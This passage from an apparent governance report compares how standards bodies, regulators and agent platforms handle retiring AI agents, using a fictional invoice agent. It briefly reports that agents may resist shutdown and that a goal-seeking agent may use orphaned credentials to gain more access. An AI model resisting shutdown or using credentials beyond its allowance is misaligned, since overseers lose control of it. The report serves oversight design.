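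Frimpong's other case is weaker. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool may have influenced how recruiters judged applicants after it was dropped, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference, since no independent account of the later hiring process exists.

Frimpong also proposes a retirement protocol that specifies what evidence an auditor should see at each step. An organization would record why it withdrew the system, preserve the system's past outputs, review incidents and near misses, and compare its procedures before and after. It would also name someone responsible for the remaining problems and give affected people a way to challenge old decisions. The organization has to preserve the outputs before anyone deletes memory, or it may destroy evidence that an affected person needs.

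As Frimpong points out, an organization that follows the protocol has to write down its own failures, and others could use that record against it. Few organizations are likely to volunteer. Frimpong suggests that regulators and large customers require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest reporting. The paper reports no trial of the protocol. The full version would be excessive for an agent that compiles a newsletter, but much of it makes sense for one that affects people's benefits, jobs or credit.

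### Ending the agent's legal authority

Removing an agent's access also doesn't necessarily release the company from what the agent says afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's actual authority from the authority it appears to have. A company can revoke the actual authority. But under common law, if the company has presented the agent as authorized, it can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation.

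The rule comes from cases about human agents. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. He was still bound to a trader who didn't know this, because he had earlier presented the agent as acting for him. Blycha and colleagues argue that the same principle applies to AI agents.

The invoice agent has been emailing suppliers for more than a year. Suppose the company retires it on June 1 but overlooks a sub-agent that uses the same address. On June 3, the sub-agent tells a supplier that a $900 freight surcharge is acceptable, and the supplier ships the goods. The supplier could argue that it reasonably relied on the message, and the company might have to pay.

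The company can reduce this risk by writing to suppliers when it retires the agent. The notice should come from an address the agent can't use, give the date the agent's authority ends, and name the person who takes over. An internal registry entry wouldn't help much, because suppliers can't see it.

Blycha and colleagues propose automating such notices by sending a revocation straight to the systems of the other companies involved, which then refuse to deal with the agent. A company that misses the notice stops accepting the agent when the agent's credential expires, so short-lived credentials would also shorten the period of legal exposure. They also pass on a warning that some agents may be able to resist shutdown, which is a reason to put the controls in systems that the agent can't change.

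The design is still a proposal, and its proponents list testing it among the open questions. They also acknowledge that new legislation would have to settle whether a public registry entry counts as notice to people who have no contract with the company. Until then, the record of the agent's retirement should include the date the company wrote to each supplier.

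## What current rules and agent platforms require

No document described below requires a company to test a retired agent's old credentials on every system. Most of them cover the earlier stages better. Five questions help compare them: whether an agent must have a named owner, whether its permission must expire, what happens if nobody acts, which system enforces the expiry, and whether anyone must verify that a retired agent has stopped.

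Official guidance on long-running agents is advisory, whereas US federal agencies must obtain authorizations for their computer systems and formerly had to renew them at least every three years. Other laws, including the EU's AI Act, may impose duties depending on how a company uses an agent. The firmest requirements in this comparison are those built into agent platforms, because a company can't skip a required field as easily as it can ignore a recommendation.

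### NIST's framework and its work on agent identity

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for organizations to aim for and states that they are not a checklist. One outcome, Govern 1.7, is having procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". Others include keeping an inventory of AI systems and documenting roles. NIST is revising the framework.

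Manage 2.4 comes closest to specifying when a company should stop an agent. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. This could cover the invoice agent after June, when it began queuing small payments without asking. It probably wouldn't apply a year later, when the agent wasn't misbehaving but had nothing left to match.

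Another item, Map 1.4, fits that case better because it asks organizations to re-evaluate the business value of an existing AI system when they assess it. But NIST sets no interval for these assessments and no consequence for skipping one, so a company could follow the framework in good faith and still let the agent run for years.

NIST's newer work deals with agents directly but is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which sets no requirements. They ask readers how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should last for one task or stay fixed. They also propose linking agents to specific users so that people remain accountable for what the agents do.

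Booth and colleagues are considering several existing standards, including the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which lets one system create, update and revoke identities in others. If the invoice agent's mailbox, accounting system and payment queue all supported SCIM, the company could close the agent's accounts in all three from one place. SCIM doesn't control access itself, though, so each system would still have to reject the agent's old tokens.

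The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk in November. NIST has released a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) NIST has also proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

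NIST's *Back to the Future* includes advice from two of its writers to give agents their own credentials, and to make those credentials short-lived if the agent is. This works well for an agent that exists for ten minutes. But a persistent agent may have no planned end, and matching its credentials to its lifetime then sets no limit on how long they last.

They also warn that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. A key left over from the invoice agent would therefore be a risk even if no outsider found it, because another of the company's own agents might find it and use it.

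### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which has the clearest guidance on enforcement. The agencies advise companies to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't listed. They also recommend that a central service check identity and permission on every request.

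Under this arrangement, removing the invoice agent from the registry would make the accounting system refuse it that night. The system would also refuse an agent that was never registered, which gives employees a reason to register theirs. But the arrangement covers only systems that consult the central service, and a supplier's web portal probably wouldn't consult it.

The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and expiry timers on work that agents delegate. This is good security but does less to stop a forgotten agent. The invoice agent finishes its job every morning, so it could get a new credential every night without anyone deciding to keep the agent running. The agencies organize their recommendations under designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, with no separate stage for retiring them.

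Under the guidance, organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its fictional examples, an organization checks a procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.

Following this advice, the manager should probably have limited the invoice agent to matching invoices and denied it access to the payment queue. The agencies also suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value process before giving it to an agent; eliminating the process would leave one less agent to retire later.

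### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first of its kind. Following it is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published a revised version in May, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

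The framework advises linking each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Of these, only the human user is clearly a named person who can decide to stop the agent. A department has the same weakness as an owning team, and a supervising agent also needs someone to answer for it. A company could therefore follow this advice and still have nobody to ask about the invoice agent.

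IMDA is firmer on time limits. It recommends that an agent's authority generally last for a set time or a single session. It also advises denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because supervisors are unreachable. If the invoice agent asked to pay $4,180 and nobody replied, the payment would not go through. This rule concerns individual actions, but a company could easily apply it to renewals too, so that an agent whose owner doesn't reply by March 31 loses its permission.

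The framework's case studies are more specific than its general advice. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept and the largest bank transfer it may make. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential does not allow.

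Under this design, the agent's authority expires each month unless a named person, the director, renews it. If the director left and nobody took over the task, the agent would have no authority to run the next payroll, and unpaid employees would soon report the problem. The case study describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works. A director who issues the same credential every month could begin to do it by habit. For an invoice agent that runs every night, a monthly credential with a payment ceiling might still be a practical compromise.

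Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows why the default length of an approval matters. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command on the user's computer is permanent for that project or command, even though commands can do more damage. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent approval spares users repeated questions, but an approval given for a one-week project can remain in force long after the project ends.

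### What the platforms do by default

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the most complete advice on retirement. Its *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends giving each agent a named expert who is responsible for its behavior, performance and eventual retirement. It also recommends recording each agent's state as one of five: development, pilot, production, deprecated or decommissioned. A deprecated agent is scheduled for retirement and gets no new connections. Moving an agent to the next state requires meeting set criteria and getting approvals.

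AWS advises companies to check what depends on an agent before retiring it. Automated steps then remove the agent's resources, revoke its permissions, update the registry and notify the systems that relied on it. Companies should also have a separate emergency switch that revokes an agent's permissions immediately.

These are recommendations to customers, and they include no expiry date. Companies find unneeded agents by reviewing all their agents every quarter. Spending half an hour per quarter on each of 300 agents takes 600 hours a year. A newsletter agent gets as many reviews as a payment agent. If a company skips a quarterly review, its agents stay in production.

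Microsoft's identity service, Entra, can give an agent an identity separate from any employee's. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, every such identity must have a sponsor, a person accountable for it, from creation. Microsoft says elsewhere that companies can assign sponsors after creation, which may mean only that they can add or change sponsors later.

Microsoft Entra uses the word "owner" differently from this report. An Entra owner is a technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials. Microsoft uses "sponsor" for the person this report has so far called the owner, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. A company that assigns only an Entra owner has someone who can repair the agent, but it may have no one responsible for deciding whether to keep it.

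Expiry in Entra is optional. A company can grant an agent's permissions through an access package, a bundle that someone approves as a whole. In *Manage agent identities in your organization*, a guide for its cloud in China, Microsoft describes these assignments as time-bound and says that sponsors get a notice about expiring ones. The end date applies only to the access in the package, so if the accounting system had also issued the invoice agent a key directly, that key would keep working.

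Anthropic's Claude Code automatically expires repeating tasks that belong to one working session, although these are the tasks that need an expiry least. As Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes, a user can type /loop to have the agent repeat a prompt at intervals, such as checking every ten minutes whether a program has finished. In the version that Classmethod's *Regular task automation* tested, a repeating task expired three days after its creation, running one last time and then deleting itself. This limited how long a forgotten loop could continue. The limit has since become seven days.

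The expiry serves a purpose because reopening an old session also restores any tasks that haven't expired. But Anthropic's cloud tasks last much longer. They run on the company's own computers, and Anthropic lists them as persisting across restarts. Whether they are halted depends on the account and its connections, not the task's age.

A seven-day limit would be too short for the invoice agent, because the analyst would have to recreate it about 52 times a year and would soon automate that step. A limit of six or twelve months on cloud tasks would be less of a burden. GitHub already pauses some scheduled workflows after a period of inactivity, so programmers are familiar with the idea.

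The table shows what each source recommends or what each product does unless the customer changes it.

| Source | Named owner | Expiry | If nobody acts | Where a limit takes effect | Checking retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Documented roles | No date | No stated consequence | Left to the organization | Safe procedures, but no specific test |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Assigned responsibility | Credentials end with the job | Agent stops and asks a person when uncertain | A central check on every request | No separate retirement stage |
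| IMDA | A person, department or supervising agent | Authority lasts for a set time or session | Unapproved actions don't go ahead | Access controls on each tool | Remove identities that are no longer required |
| AWS | Named expert | No date; quarterly reviews | Agent keeps its current state | Permissions, once someone revokes them | Clean removal is the aim, but no specific test |
| Microsoft | Sponsor, required by the software | Optional, through access packages | Sponsorship passes to a departed sponsor's manager | Entra, for the access in a package | Sign-in logs can help |
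| Anthropic, /loop tasks | The user | Seven days | Task runs once more and deletes itself | The scheduler | Other systems need their own check |
| Anthropic, cloud tasks | The account holder | Persists across restarts | Task continues while its account and connections work | The scheduler | Other systems need their own check |

### The analyst leaves on a Friday

Suppose the analyst leaves the company on a Friday, and the personnel department records the departure the same day. The invoice agent is due to run at 2 a.m. on Monday.

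In the first case, the agent has its own identity in Entra, and the analyst is its sponsor. Microsoft states that when a sponsor leaves, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. The agent's identity doesn't depend on the analyst's account, so the agent runs as usual on Monday, and the payments are in the queue early that morning.

The company's settings determine whether the manager is told about any of this. Microsoft offers three tasks that a company can add to the automated steps it runs when someone leaves or changes jobs. Two email the manager and any cosponsors, and the third transfers sponsorship to the manager. None stops the agent. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, agents "silently transfer" if the company hasn't set up these steps.

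One Microsoft page calls the transfer automatic, while another lists it as a task to configure. Most likely, the transfer happens automatically when a sponsor leaves, and the configured steps add the emails and cover people who change jobs. If so, without those steps the analyst would have remained the original invoice agent's sponsor, because in September she only moved to another department. A company can check this by creating a harmless agent, making a test account its sponsor, and then moving or removing that account.

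Microsoft presents the transfer as a way to prevent orphaned agents, but if the manager isn't notified, the agent is still orphaned until the manager learns of it and accepts it.

Once the manager does know, he can disable the agent as its sponsor, but he can't turn it back on or change its application settings. If the limit on unconfirmed payments is one of those settings, he can't make the agent go back to asking before small payments. He can only switch it off. He would then need a technical owner or an administrator to turn it back on, and the technical owner may have been the analyst. A cautious manager could reasonably leave the agent running. The company should therefore appoint a second technical owner while the first is still there.

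In the second case, the agent is a scheduled task in Claude Code, and the result depends on which of Anthropic's three kinds of scheduling the analyst chose. Anthropic recommends the cloud for work that has to run reliably without the user's machine, as the invoice agent does. The last column assumes that the IT department has collected and switched off the analyst's laptop but hasn't yet closed her accounts.

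| Kind of task | Where it runs | What it needs | Monday at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Anthropic's computers | Her account and its connections | Runs |
| Desktop | Her laptop | The laptop switched on | Doesn't run |
| /loop | Her laptop | The laptop on and the session open | Doesn't run |

A cloud task would email suppliers on Monday in the name of an analyst who no longer works there. If IT had closed her accounts on Friday, the task would probably fail for lack of access, and a colleague would find the payment queue empty. The colleague would then have to work out what the agent did and either rebuild it or match the invoices by hand, perhaps without the analyst's instructions.

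Microsoft's arrangement is better if the company still needs the agent, because the work continues and someone is at least nominally responsible. If the company no longer needs it, Claude Code's is better, provided the IT department closes accounts promptly. Neither arrangement requires anyone to decide on Monday whether the company wants the agent.

A company could get closer to a real decision by combining two Entra features. When a sponsor leaves, the company could use the email to ask the manager to accept the agent, and an administrator could give the agent a new access package that lasts 14 days. If the manager accepted, they would request a longer package. If they did nothing, the agent would lose the access in the 14-day package, though the company would still have to find any keys issued outside it.

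### Missed reviews and unverified retirements

Guidance is weakest on how to verify that an agent has been retired. AWS comes closest, because it says retirement should leave no orphaned resources or "dangling permissions" and asks companies to define checks for each change of state. A company could require every system to refuse the agent's old token before anyone can mark its entry "decommissioned" and close it, but AWS does not suggest this check.

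Microsoft's customers can search Entra's sign-in records by type of agent. The records would show whether a disabled invoice agent was still trying to sign in, and so whether someone had missed a trigger. But they might not show the use of a key that the accounting system itself issued, or a payment already in the queue.

Most of the documents also barely address missed reviews. IMDA covers a supervisor who doesn't answer an agent's request for approval, and the six agencies want an agent to stop and ask when it is uncertain. Neither situation arises when an agent runs smoothly and nobody reviews it. Under NIST's framework or AWS's quarterly reviews, that agent keeps running, because a missed review doesn't cause its approval to expire.

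Both gaps probably have practical causes. A vendor can easily add a sponsor field to its own software, but confirming that an agent has stopped takes evidence from other companies' systems. Stopping agents by default would lead to complaints from customers whose agents were still useful.

A company can raise both points before it buys. It could ask the vendor to use a test account to show what happens to an agent when its owner leaves and when its approval expires. It could then retire the test agent and ask to see the record of a refused request.
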